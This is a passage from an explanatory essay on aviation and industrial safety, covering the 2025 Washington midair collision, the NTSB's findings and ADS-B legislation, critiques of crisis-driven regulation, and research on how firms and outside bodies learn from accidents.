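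The group's next attempt was documented. In 2022 it proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, chosen from automated reports of close encounters. One was the place where Route 4 met the runway 33 approach. The group also proposed new boundaries for helicopter zones, following complaints about noise. The FAA changed the boundaries but rejected the hotspots, because it uses that term for places on the ground. The objection to the word was reasonable, but the charting office doesn't seem to have suggested another. After the crash, the FAA added "cautionary areas" to the chart.

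The FAA's own rules also required a review of each helicopter chart every year, but the agency could not show investigators that it had ever done one for Washington.

Pilots and controllers had worked out their own precautions. Coast Guard crews commonly avoided the routes near the airport when runway 33 was in use. Controllers usually told Army helicopters to wait until a jet had landed, but no written procedure required this. Several Army pilots, including the battalion's commander, believed that the 200-foot ceiling alone kept them clear of airliners. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and did not tell the Black Hawk to wait.

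### What the databases held

The FAA also had years of data on close encounters near the airport. Homendy gives counts from several sources, which cover slightly different periods and distances.

| Source | Encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport | Use before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline crews' confidential reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own; the FAA had limited access |
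| ARIA, an FAA tool that flags risky encounters | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed its automated reports one by one |
| PDARS, an FAA archive of radar data | 348 within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use it to count close encounters |
| Army hazard reports | None about near collisions in the area | None to review |

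The ARIA figure totals more than 15,000 encounters, which politicians and reporters have called near misses. Most probably weren't, because a distance of a mile is not alarming when one pilot can see the other aircraft and has agreed to avoid it. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are much harder to dismiss as routine.

ARIA produced 874 automated reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter pilot keeping clear by eye could come very close to a jet without breaking one. They didn't normally look up what pilots and controllers had reported about the same airspace. The FAA also had no standard measure of how close was too close, which made it difficult to compare Washington with other airports or to see whether the problem was getting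 worse.

PSA could see its own pilots' reports and some data on cockpit collision warnings through the pooled system that airlines share with the FAA, but it could not see the FAA's radar-based counts. PSA often reviewed a warning months after the event.

The Army knew less about the risk than the other organisations involved. It took no part in the pooled system, did not ask the FAA for data, and did not analyse recordings from its own helicopters, which would probably have shown how often they flew above the route's ceiling. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Better information might well have changed how the Army flew, since another helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its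 aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

### The receiver that neither aircraft had built in

Since 2020 the FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In, the matching receiver, shows pilots where nearby aircraft are and can warn them aloud, but the FAA has never required it.

In 2008, the NTSB urged the FAA to adopt both broadcasting equipment and receivers, saying that the receiver would make an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially around airports. In 2010, the FAA called a receiver requirement premature, according to a hearing excerpt from the Office of Senator Cantwell. After two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB asked for receivers in air tour and charter aircraft. The FAA requested a meeting to clarify this, then decided that it didn't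 need one. In June 2023, it replied that its existing requirements were adequate, and it repeated this on 6 November 2024, less than three months before the Washington collision. In the summer of 2025, an FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported requiring receivers in every aircraft that has to broadcast.

The requests that followed Ketchikan would not have covered either aircraft in the Washington collision, because one was a scheduled airliner and the other belonged to the Army. To cover them, the FAA would have had to act on the broader advice from 2008.

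The jet's older warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, without indicating where to look. By design, it could not order the crew to climb or descend so near the ground. In an NTSB simulation, an ADS-B In receiver gave the first warning 59 seconds before impact, with the helicopter's direction and distance. Homendy has told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried one (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*). The final report is more cautious, concluding that the crew could have acted earlier with one.

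An app on the helicopter pilots' tablets could display nearby traffic, and in a simulation it raised an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots were flying low at night in night vision goggles, probably with the tablets strapped to their thighs, and the tablets' sound did not feed into their helmets.

### The final report and the FAA's response

The board adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, followed by the agency's failure to review its routes and data and its failure to act on recommendations. The board also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of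 the airplane, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

Several of the recommendations would improve the record. The board wants the FAA to define a close encounter by distance, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft have been in one of the more serious kinds. It also wants towers to log when and why they assign both helicopters and airliners to one controller. The Washington tower used to do this, but a 2023 change to its procedures dropped the requirement.

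On 11 March 2025 the NTSB made an urgent request for the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether, and the board closed the request as "Exceeds Recommended Action".

The FAA was slower to share its analysis. In April 2025 it published a study of helicopter routes at airports around the country that left out Washington. It told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had since studied Washington in depth, but it had not handed over that study by the time the board finished its report. The agency also audited every helicopter chart in the country and aimed to update them by late October 2026. Versprille (2026), in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*, reported that Homendy was not satisfied with the FAA's search for similar risks elsewhere. Airlines had complained to her that nobody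 at the agency was listening to their concerns about Burbank, California. The FAA responded that it had lowered the traffic at a neighbouring airport that month.

### ROTOR against ALERT

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The bill required ADS-B In receivers wherever ADS-B Out was mandatory and tightened the exemption that let military aircraft fly without broadcasting. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reports that the bill needed a two-thirds majority in the House under fast-track rules and fell one vote short.

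House committee leaders intended their own bill, the ALERT Act, to cover all 50 recommendations, but the NTSB refused to support it. Homendy and Graham (2026), writing with the other board members and senior staff, told the committees that many of its main provisions fell short. In a clause-by-clause comparison, the NTSB objected that the bill required only equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals, not working equipment. In much of the airspace, the bill covered only turbine-powered civil aircraft. A committee would negotiate the details, and the FAA would have to adopt whatever the committee recommended. Elsewhere, the bill called for advice where the board had asked for action. For example, the board wanted technology that alerts people to blocked radio calls, but the bill provided only for a feasibility assessment.

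The House's approach had some merit. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Says ALERT Act Falls Short of Safety Goals* lists manufacturers, airlines and controllers among the committee's members, and they know which equipment will fit in which cockpits. One of the systems the board wanted in helicopters did not yet have a finished technical standard. The House bill also addressed many more of the board's recommendations than ROTOR did. But the FAA had already spent years discussing ADS-B In, and another committee would have given it a defensible reason to keep discussing it.

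The House rewrote the bill with the NTSB's help. In March 2026 the board said the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies carried it out (NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026)). The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

The two chambers then failed to agree on a single text. Much of the dispute was over military aircraft, because the House bill exempted fighters, bombers and drones from its equipment deadline. On 27 July, when Congress was in recess or about to be, Homendy called for the action that lawmakers had "promised months ago". Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that giving pilots some extra information soon was better than waiting six or seven years for a perfect system. He said the FAA could proceed with ADS-B without Congress but would prefer its direction.

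Negotiators settled the civilian terms on 17 November and the military ones on 7 December 2026. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the combined bill requires ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on all aircraft that must broadcast, including military ones. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that routine and proficiency flights will no longer count as sensitive missions exempt from broadcasting. The Black Hawk was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, and the military had treated its route as sensitive.

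Larger aircraft will need built-in displays with audible alerts, while some others may use portable devices. The pilots' union had argued against relying on portable devices (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*), and the tablets in the Black Hawk support its case. But Homendy pointed out that a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, with a tablet and a headset, would equip even the oldest small aeroplane. A portable device is a sensible compromise if the pilot can hear its alerts.

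The bill was not yet law when its sponsors announced the deal, and 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open. The sponsors expected to attach the bill to a year-end package, possibly a government funding bill due for a vote that week (ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026)). If the bill passes and everyone meets the deadline, the receivers will be in place 23 years after the NTSB urged the FAA to adopt them.

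### Which step failed?

The Army failed at the first step because it recorded almost nothing about its own close encounters. PSA recorded its share of the information but had no access to the FAA systems that held the rest. The FAA had most of the information, and its own controllers had found the pattern in it, but the agency failed to act. This failure mattered most because only the FAA could move the route.

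The FAA did not have to predict the accident from statistics, because controllers had told it where the danger was. From the statistics alone, a manager could have concluded that visual separation worked. Thousands of encounters had ended safely, and landings on runway 33 were uncommon enough that one Army pilot had met fewer than ten in about 200 flights along Route 4. Moving the route would almost certainly have prevented the collision, but a label on the chart might not have, since the helicopter crew believed they could see the jet.

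Cost explains little of the FAA's inaction on the route. Security may explain some of it, though the agency managed without that stretch of Route 4 after the collision. The more likely reason is that nobody was required to respond to the controllers. Their group was informal, and its members recalled little feedback from senior managers, who were under pressure to keep traffic moving. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The controllers' warning also stayed inside the FAA, the agency responsible for the route. An NTSB recommendation would at least have required a written reply, but the board appears to have made no request about Route 4 until March 2025.

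A formal request might not have been enough either. The NTSB sent the FAA formal requests for ADS-B In, and the FAA refused them in writing.

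## Do rules written after accidents only prevent the last accident?

The FAA took the most dangerous stretch of Route 4 off its charts about six weeks after 67 people died there. Critics call this tombstone regulation, meaning safety rules that governments adopt only after people die. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces the pattern to nineteenth-century mining and railway accidents.

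"Tombstone agency" is an insult that now usually refers to the FAA. The earliest use cited in Popik's *Tombstone Agency* is from a 1977 newspaper interview with James King, a member of the NTSB, who wondered whether his own board had to be one. The label was somewhat unfair to the NTSB, since its job is to investigate accidents. In June 1996, a month after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, Mary Schiavo, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, applied the phrase to the FAA. She told Congress that the agency waited for a major loss of life before changing anything.

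People who make this criticism tend to treat three complaints as one: that safety rules come too late, that lawmakers write them in haste, and that they fit the last accident too closely. Writing rules faster would reduce the delay but leave less time to get them right.

### Too late and too hasty

In *The FAA*, Lutte and Bowen tested the agency's nickname, the "tombstone agency", against the six scheduled U.S. airline crashes between 1988 and 1999 that each killed at least 100 people. They compared the FAA's inspections, penalties and new rules in the year before each crash and the year after, giving more weight to activities that industry experts thought improved safety. Activity rose after all four crashes in the United States, by between 5 percent (USAir 427) and 268 percent (ValuJet). It fell by about a tenth after the two crashes abroad.

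This is fair evidence that crashes at home prompt the FAA to act, but an agency that was learning from accidents would show the same rise. One of the two crashes abroad was the bombing of Pan Am 103 over Lockerbie, which gave inspectors little reason to look harder at maintenance. The ValuJet case is better evidence that the FAA acts late. The agency had fined the airline $200,000 in the year before its crash, the only fine above $100,000 in the study, so it evidently knew that something was wrong.

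Safety changes can be slow even after a disaster. A Boeing 727 and a private plane collided over San Diego in 1978, and a year later Washington Monthly complained that there was still no collision warning system, partly because controllers wanted the system on the ground with them.

After TWA Flight 800 crashed, many people first suspected a bomb or a missile, and new airport security measures took about three months, while the fuel tank rule took 12 years. According to Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a White House commission proposed the security measures 45 days after it was created, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. They would cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, although nothing in the wreckage pointed to a bomb. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that officials themselves doubted the terrorism theory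 but thought saying so would look callous.

They explain such episodes with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, these judgements spread. Some people adopt a fear because others seem to have it, and some who doubt it keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The more people talk about the danger, the more plausible it seems, and politicians come under pressure to act. Activists, companies and officials can start a cascade on purpose.

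Kuran and Sunstein argued that the new security measures might even cause deaths by pushing travellers into cars, which are far more dangerous than airliners. Their example looks weaker now, because less than three years later hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, so terrorism in the air was not a minor risk. But the measures did not stop the hijackers. Kuran and Sunstein also accepted that public campaigns can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They proposed remedies including scientific peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public website of risk information, where people could check a frightening story against the figures.

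### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes a similar argument about American finance and calls it the iron law of financial regulation. As she summarises it in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Congress passes major financial laws during crises, when it knows little about what has happened. It therefore picks ready-made solutions that often suit the problem badly, and checks and balances make the laws hard to repeal.

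In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) tested part of this on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Congress passed ten of them during three financial crises or in the two years after each. She estimates that the odds of Congress passing such a law in a given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as at other times. The crisis laws were also more complex and were followed by more regulation, although one of the crises had much less effect than the other two.

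Romano acknowledges that none of this shows the laws were bad. If a crisis exposes a real gap in the rules, Congress should pass more laws. Giannetti (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, considers the theory ambiguous. Politicians may add poor rules to look decisive, but a complicated financial system may also need complicated rules.

Romano proposes putting an expiry date on crisis laws. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), a panel of independent experts would review each law after five or six years, and Congress would have to vote on whether to repeal, replace or renew it.

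Other scholars doubt that crises have such uniform effects. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) present ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, in which governments' responses range from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. Their closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, notes that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have brought no significant new regulation, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 did not need a crisis. They chose cases in which some change usually followed, so the book can't show how often crises lead to rules.

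A different possible answer to Romano's complaint about missing information is to have a permanent body of expert investigators in place before the crisis. The train control law supports this, because Congress passed it in a hurry but could draw on decades of work by the NTSB.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse. Victims' families campaigned for better pilot standards, and in 2010 Congress required first officers at airlines to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. They had previously needed only 250, according to ALPA's *Putting Public Safety Over Politics* (2023).

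The Colgan captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, so the new minimum would not have disqualified either of them. The first officer lacked the higher certificate she would have needed under the rule, but she already had enough hours for it. William Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, sympathised with the rule's aim but doubted before it took effect that it would achieve what Congress wanted.

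ALPA, the pilots' union, defends the rule by pointing to a 99.8 percent fall in airline deaths over the 14 years to 2023. But the rule took effect only in August 2013, so that period includes about four years without it. The same law also made many other changes, and ALPA (2026) lists better records on pilots, training in how to recover when an aircraft gets out of control, and stricter limits on duty hours. The union also has a financial interest in the rule, since its members can bargain for better pay when qualified pilots are scarce.

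The Air Current finds little evidence linking flight hours to accidents and says there probably never will be much, because pilots' experience varies widely. It says the rule may still have helped indirectly, by giving pilots more power to resist commercial pressure.

The 1,500-hour rule has little to do with the accident that led to it, so it is a poor example of a rule that fits the last accident too closely. The recovery training deals directly with what the captain did wrong and is much easier to defend.

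### Locked cockpit doors

Cockpit door locks were matched much more closely to the disaster that prompted them, and they introduced a new danger. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the US Secretary of Transportation formed a Rapid Response Team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the team decided that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the risk of an intruder. International standards soon called for doors that pilots could lock from their seats and that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry.

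The designers did allow for pilots who fell ill. On an Airbus A320, someone outside the cockpit can type in an emergency code. If nobody inside responds within 15 seconds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a pilot can refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes, presumably in case a hijacker has forced the crew to reveal the code.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. A doctor had diagnosed the co-pilot with a possible psychosis two weeks earlier, but nobody had told the airline. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

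The BEA concluded that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit when they first required the doors or when they later refined the rules. Yet they had evidence of one. The bureau searched accident databases back to 1980 and found 12 earlier cases in which a crew member had crashed an aircraft deliberately, might have done so, or had put a flight at risk because of a mental disorder. Seven happened before September 2001, including EgyptAir 990, whose relief co-pilot was alone in the cockpit when the dive began. In November 2013, with the new doors in use, the captain of a Mozambican airliner set the autopilot to descend into the ground in Namibia while his co-pilot was out of the cockpit. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking before the crash, which killed all 33 people on board.

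The Los Angeles Times' *How do you open a cockpit door from the outside?* (2015) reported that airlines in the United States avoided leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit before the Germanwings crash. Three days after the crash, the European regulator advised airlines to consider the same precaution. A second person can open the door and may interrupt a suicidal pilot, but some of the earlier crashes happened with both pilots present.

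The bureau did not recommend redesigning the doors because it judged an attack to be a greater threat than a suicidal pilot, and the alternatives it considered either weakened security or cost more for little benefit. It was probably right, but the two-person precaution was available in 2001 and would have made the locks less dangerous. The rule-makers erred by drawing on the most memorable disaster and neglecting the others on file.

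### Double-hulled tankers

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that a rock could tear the outer hull without reaching the oil. The law gave owners of older ships time to comply, and Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* reported that the change would take 25 years.

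In *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, Yip, Talley and Jin analysed accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. They estimated that a double hull reduced the average spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in tank barge accidents. Few post-accident rules have had their effects measured this well. It was possible here because ships with and without double hulls were having accidents in the same years, whereas every American airline had to follow the 1,500-hour rule from the same date.

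A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the new hulls. Spills in American waters had already fallen between 1991 and 1995, and a 1998 review by the National Academies attributed this to several changes, including greater awareness among owners and operators. The review also warned that some double-hulled ships, mostly smaller ones without a lengthwise division through their cargo tanks, would protect less well in some accidents. Double hulls make spills smaller once an accident has happened, according to PWSRCAC's *Double hull tanker review*, but they do not stop ships from running aground.

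The tanker law also shows a weakness in extending Romano's idea of expiry dates beyond finance. A review after five or six years would have found fewer spills, but few new double-hulled ships that could explain the decline. Owners who expected the requirement to lapse might have delayed ordering them.

### When old accidents are a good guide

Past accidents are the most useful guide to hazards that don't change in response to the rules. Ships still run aground much as they did in 1989, and a second hull helps whether the cause was a tired officer or a broken rudder. Past accidents are a less reliable guide when people adapt. A hijacker who can't get through the cockpit door may try something else, and Romano notes that financial firms' responses to new rules create risks that regulators can't accurately foresee. Old cases also become less useful when the technology changes quickly, as AI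 does.

Many hazards do come back, though. The DC-10's cargo door blew out twice in two years. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, involved the same flight control software as the first, less than five months earlier. Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety* cites the two crashes, which killed nearly 350 people, as a sign that the FAA is still reactive. But if the FAA had grounded the aircraft after the first crash, the second would not have happened, so a rule that prevented only a repeat of the last accident would have been enough.

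Accidents also reveal things that analysis has missed, such as the worn sleeves behind the fuel tank explosion at Bangalore.

### Looking for hazards in advance

The usual proposal for getting ahead of accidents is a safety management system (SMS), a formal routine in which a company looks for hazards in its operations, rates how likely and serious each one is, decides what to do about it and later checks whether the fix worked. For example, an airline planning flights to a mountain airport would work out what could go wrong on the approach before the first flight. ALPA lists these systems among the changes in the 2010 law, so this proposed remedy for tombstone regulation was itself written into law after a crash. Scheduled US airlines have had to run an SMS since 2018, and in 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter operators and some manufacturers.

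It is hard to show whether safety management systems reduce crashes. Fatal airline accidents in the United States were already so rare by 2018 that halving the risk would barely change the totals for years. Airlines were also adapting to the other changes in the 2010 law, so a fall in deaths would not show which change had worked.

When companies are required to look for hazards in advance, the failures are easier to find than the successes. PSA Airlines had to run a safety management system (SMS) but was slow to review its pilots' collision warnings, and the hazard analyses at the chemical company KMCO left out the remotely operated valves that an insurance report had recommended. These cases make the approach seem less effective than it is, because nobody investigates an accident that a good analysis prevented.

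The advice was already in KMCO's files, so the company did not have to imagine a new hazard. The team that approved the cockpit doors could have looked up EgyptAir 990. People get many of their ideas about what could go wrong from what has gone wrong before, so a company that never reads about other firms' accidents will probably miss hazards those firms have already discovered.

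## Do outside bodies keep lessons better than companies do?

KMCO's neglect of its own files proves little about companies in general. A fair test would assign outside investigators to half of a few hundred similar firms and leave the rest to learn for themselves. Over several decades, researchers would then count how often each group repeated an accident that somebody had already explained.

Nobody has tested whether outside bodies keep lessons better than companies do, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The NTSB investigates accidents at every American airline, so there is no group of airlines without outside investigators to compare them with. Comparing countries with strong and weak investigation boards would not isolate the boards' effect, because those countries also differ in wealth, aircraft and regulation.

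Researchers have tested only parts of this question. Some have asked whether firms become safer after their own failures or after other firms' failures. Others have measured what happens when a regulator inspects a workplace or names a violator in the press. These studies give some idea of where outsiders help, though they don't directly compare a board's memory with a company's.

### Whose failures do firms learn from?

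Airlines are a good subject because the NTSB keeps a file on each accident. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the board's reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then tested whether an airline's accidents and incidents over the previous three years predicted its later rate per 100,000 departures.

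Airlines with more past events had slightly fewer later on, but the variety of causes mattered more. When the causes of an airline's recent events were one standard deviation more varied, it later had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. Haunschild and Sullivan think that people tend to settle on a simple answer after similar accidents, such as blaming the pilot, but look for what the accidents have in common when they differ. One executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing. In the other, mechanics dealt with an engine warning light but forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline eventually traced both accidents to its own pressure for on-time departures.

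The big carriers got no such benefit from variety. They seem to have improved as the whole industry gained experience, which Haunschild and Sullivan measured by the total miles all airlines had flown. But that total rose alongside other changes, such as new rules, better aircraft and lessons from other airlines' accidents, so the study can't isolate the effect of the NTSB's recommendations.

In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) found that other banks' failures and near-failures did the most to help a US commercial bank survive when they happened in its own local market. Bankers presumably hear about local trouble without anyone's help, so an outside record should be most useful for failures too far away for them to hear about.

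Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, come closest to testing outside memory directly. Using data on US freight railways from 1975 to 2001, they separated four ways in which a railway might learn:

- It could analyse its own accidents.
- It could copy what other railways did after theirs.
- It could adopt recommendations that an outside agency made after a particular accident.
- It could respond to regulation based on an agency's analysis of accidents across the whole system.

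The railways learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own, and they learned those lessons through outside recommendations and regulation. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011, similarly reports that how quickly airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored their industry.

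Taken at face value, this is good support for external memory. But the statistics behind this kind of research have a serious problem.

### Learning that shows up in random data

Many of these studies use running totals of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. If more past failures go with fewer new ones, the researchers conclude that the organisation has learned.

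*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test of this method on simulated data. Each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 percent chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes, so there was no learning to detect. The method usually found strong evidence of learning anyway. Between one failure and the next, the failure count stays the same while the success count rises, and the stretch always ends in a failure. The calculation therefore makes failure look more likely as successes accumulate, and makes past failures look protective. Running totals also drift over time, which makes the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable.

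The usual method also suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths when it was applied to real data on American liver transplants, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced in random data. A simpler check of more than 111,000 transplants found no sign that a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same hospital safer. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die.

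In a well-known study of space launches, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, and estimated that after a year organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. These percentages come from a model based on running totals of successes and failures, not from questioning engineers, so they deserve little weight until somebody repeats the analysis another way.

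The study's usual example is more persuasive than its numbers. In 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. Early the next year, foam struck Columbia, which broke up, killing all seven crew members. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and a major investigation produced 29 recommendations. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes Desai's advice to analyse small failures and near misses without waiting for a disaster.

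The critics also list the airline study, but it holds up better. It used a rolling three-year window, which is close to the remedy they recommend, and its main finding concerns the variety of past causes more than their number. The list also includes an earlier railway study by Baum and Dahlin, which is a reason for some caution about their 2025 result, although no other study addresses the question as directly.

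### What inspections do

The evidence on outside pressure is much stronger, because governments have sometimes chosen at random which workplaces to inspect. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, did this in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent (plausible range 2 to 18 percent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

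Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller injury logs, so a plant can look more dangerous just after it has become safer. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that his team avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims instead. He also said that the improvement in safety after inspections seemed to last at least five years.

The experiment was less random than the title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate.

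A larger study of a federal programme did use random selection. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, OSHA drew from 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces to choose which to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, serious injuries were 3 percent lower at the chosen workplaces, or 4 percent lower at those that inspectors actually visited. The effect is small, and if inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100.

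Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a bigger benefit from the same programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Part of the gap probably arises because some workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected later anyway, which made the comparison group safer than it would otherwise have been. They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

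Inspections probably make workplaces somewhat safer, but it is unclear how long the effect lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019) found an improvement in the calendar year after an inspection cycle and none after that, so a firm may need another inspection before long.

### What publicity does

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, typically $40,000. Firms fined just under the cutoff had broken the rules about as badly but got no publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how a press release affected other firms nearby.

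According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, violations fell by 73 percent at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) puts the fall at 36 percent within 10 kilometres and about 30 percent within 50. Injuries also fell.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, inspectors made about 311 visits to similar workplaces within 50 kilometres and found roughly 30 percent fewer violations. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace directly cut its later violations by 48 percent. The release therefore had a little under two-thirds of the effect of an inspection at each of the 311 visits, equivalent to about 200 inspections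 in total. The exact number depends on the earlier study being right, but only a large error would make press releases seem not worth issuing.

Firms may have learned very little about safety from their neighbours' failures. Evidence from Johnson (2022) suggests that employers mostly wanted to avoid trouble with their own workers, and the effects were larger where unions and local newspapers were strong. A factory owner probably already knew that a machine had no guard, and the press release gave the owner a reason to fit one.

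So the results are better evidence of whether firms act on a lesson than of whether they remember it. They also come from a regulator that issues fines. An NTSB report brings publicity too, but no fine, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on other firms in the same way. The pressure also depends on the agency continuing to inspect. OSHA did 20 percent fewer inspections during six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Labor Department figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office released in February 2026.

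### An industry that set up its own memory

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped through it. A gauge seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and its fuel was not damaged.

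Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor had been running at almost full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted.

President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned in a memo, more than a year before the accident, that a repeat of Davis-Besse at full power might well damage the fuel. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's regulator, had also spotted the danger in January 1978. Neither organisation warned the operators of other plants. News of United's near miss before TWA 514 had also failed to reach other airlines, but in the nuclear case the regulator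 knew of the danger as well as the company, so simply telling an outside body would not have been enough.

The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry owns and funds, in December 1979. INPO collects reports of faults and mishaps from every American nuclear plant, analyses the important ones and sends warnings to the other plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant every couple of years to check whether it has acted on the warnings, and then grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, but the public does not see the reports.

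INPO therefore works on all four steps, from capturing a lesson to checking that somebody has acted on it, whereas a board can only recommend action. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more serious accident could have ended the industry. Utilities also had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another.

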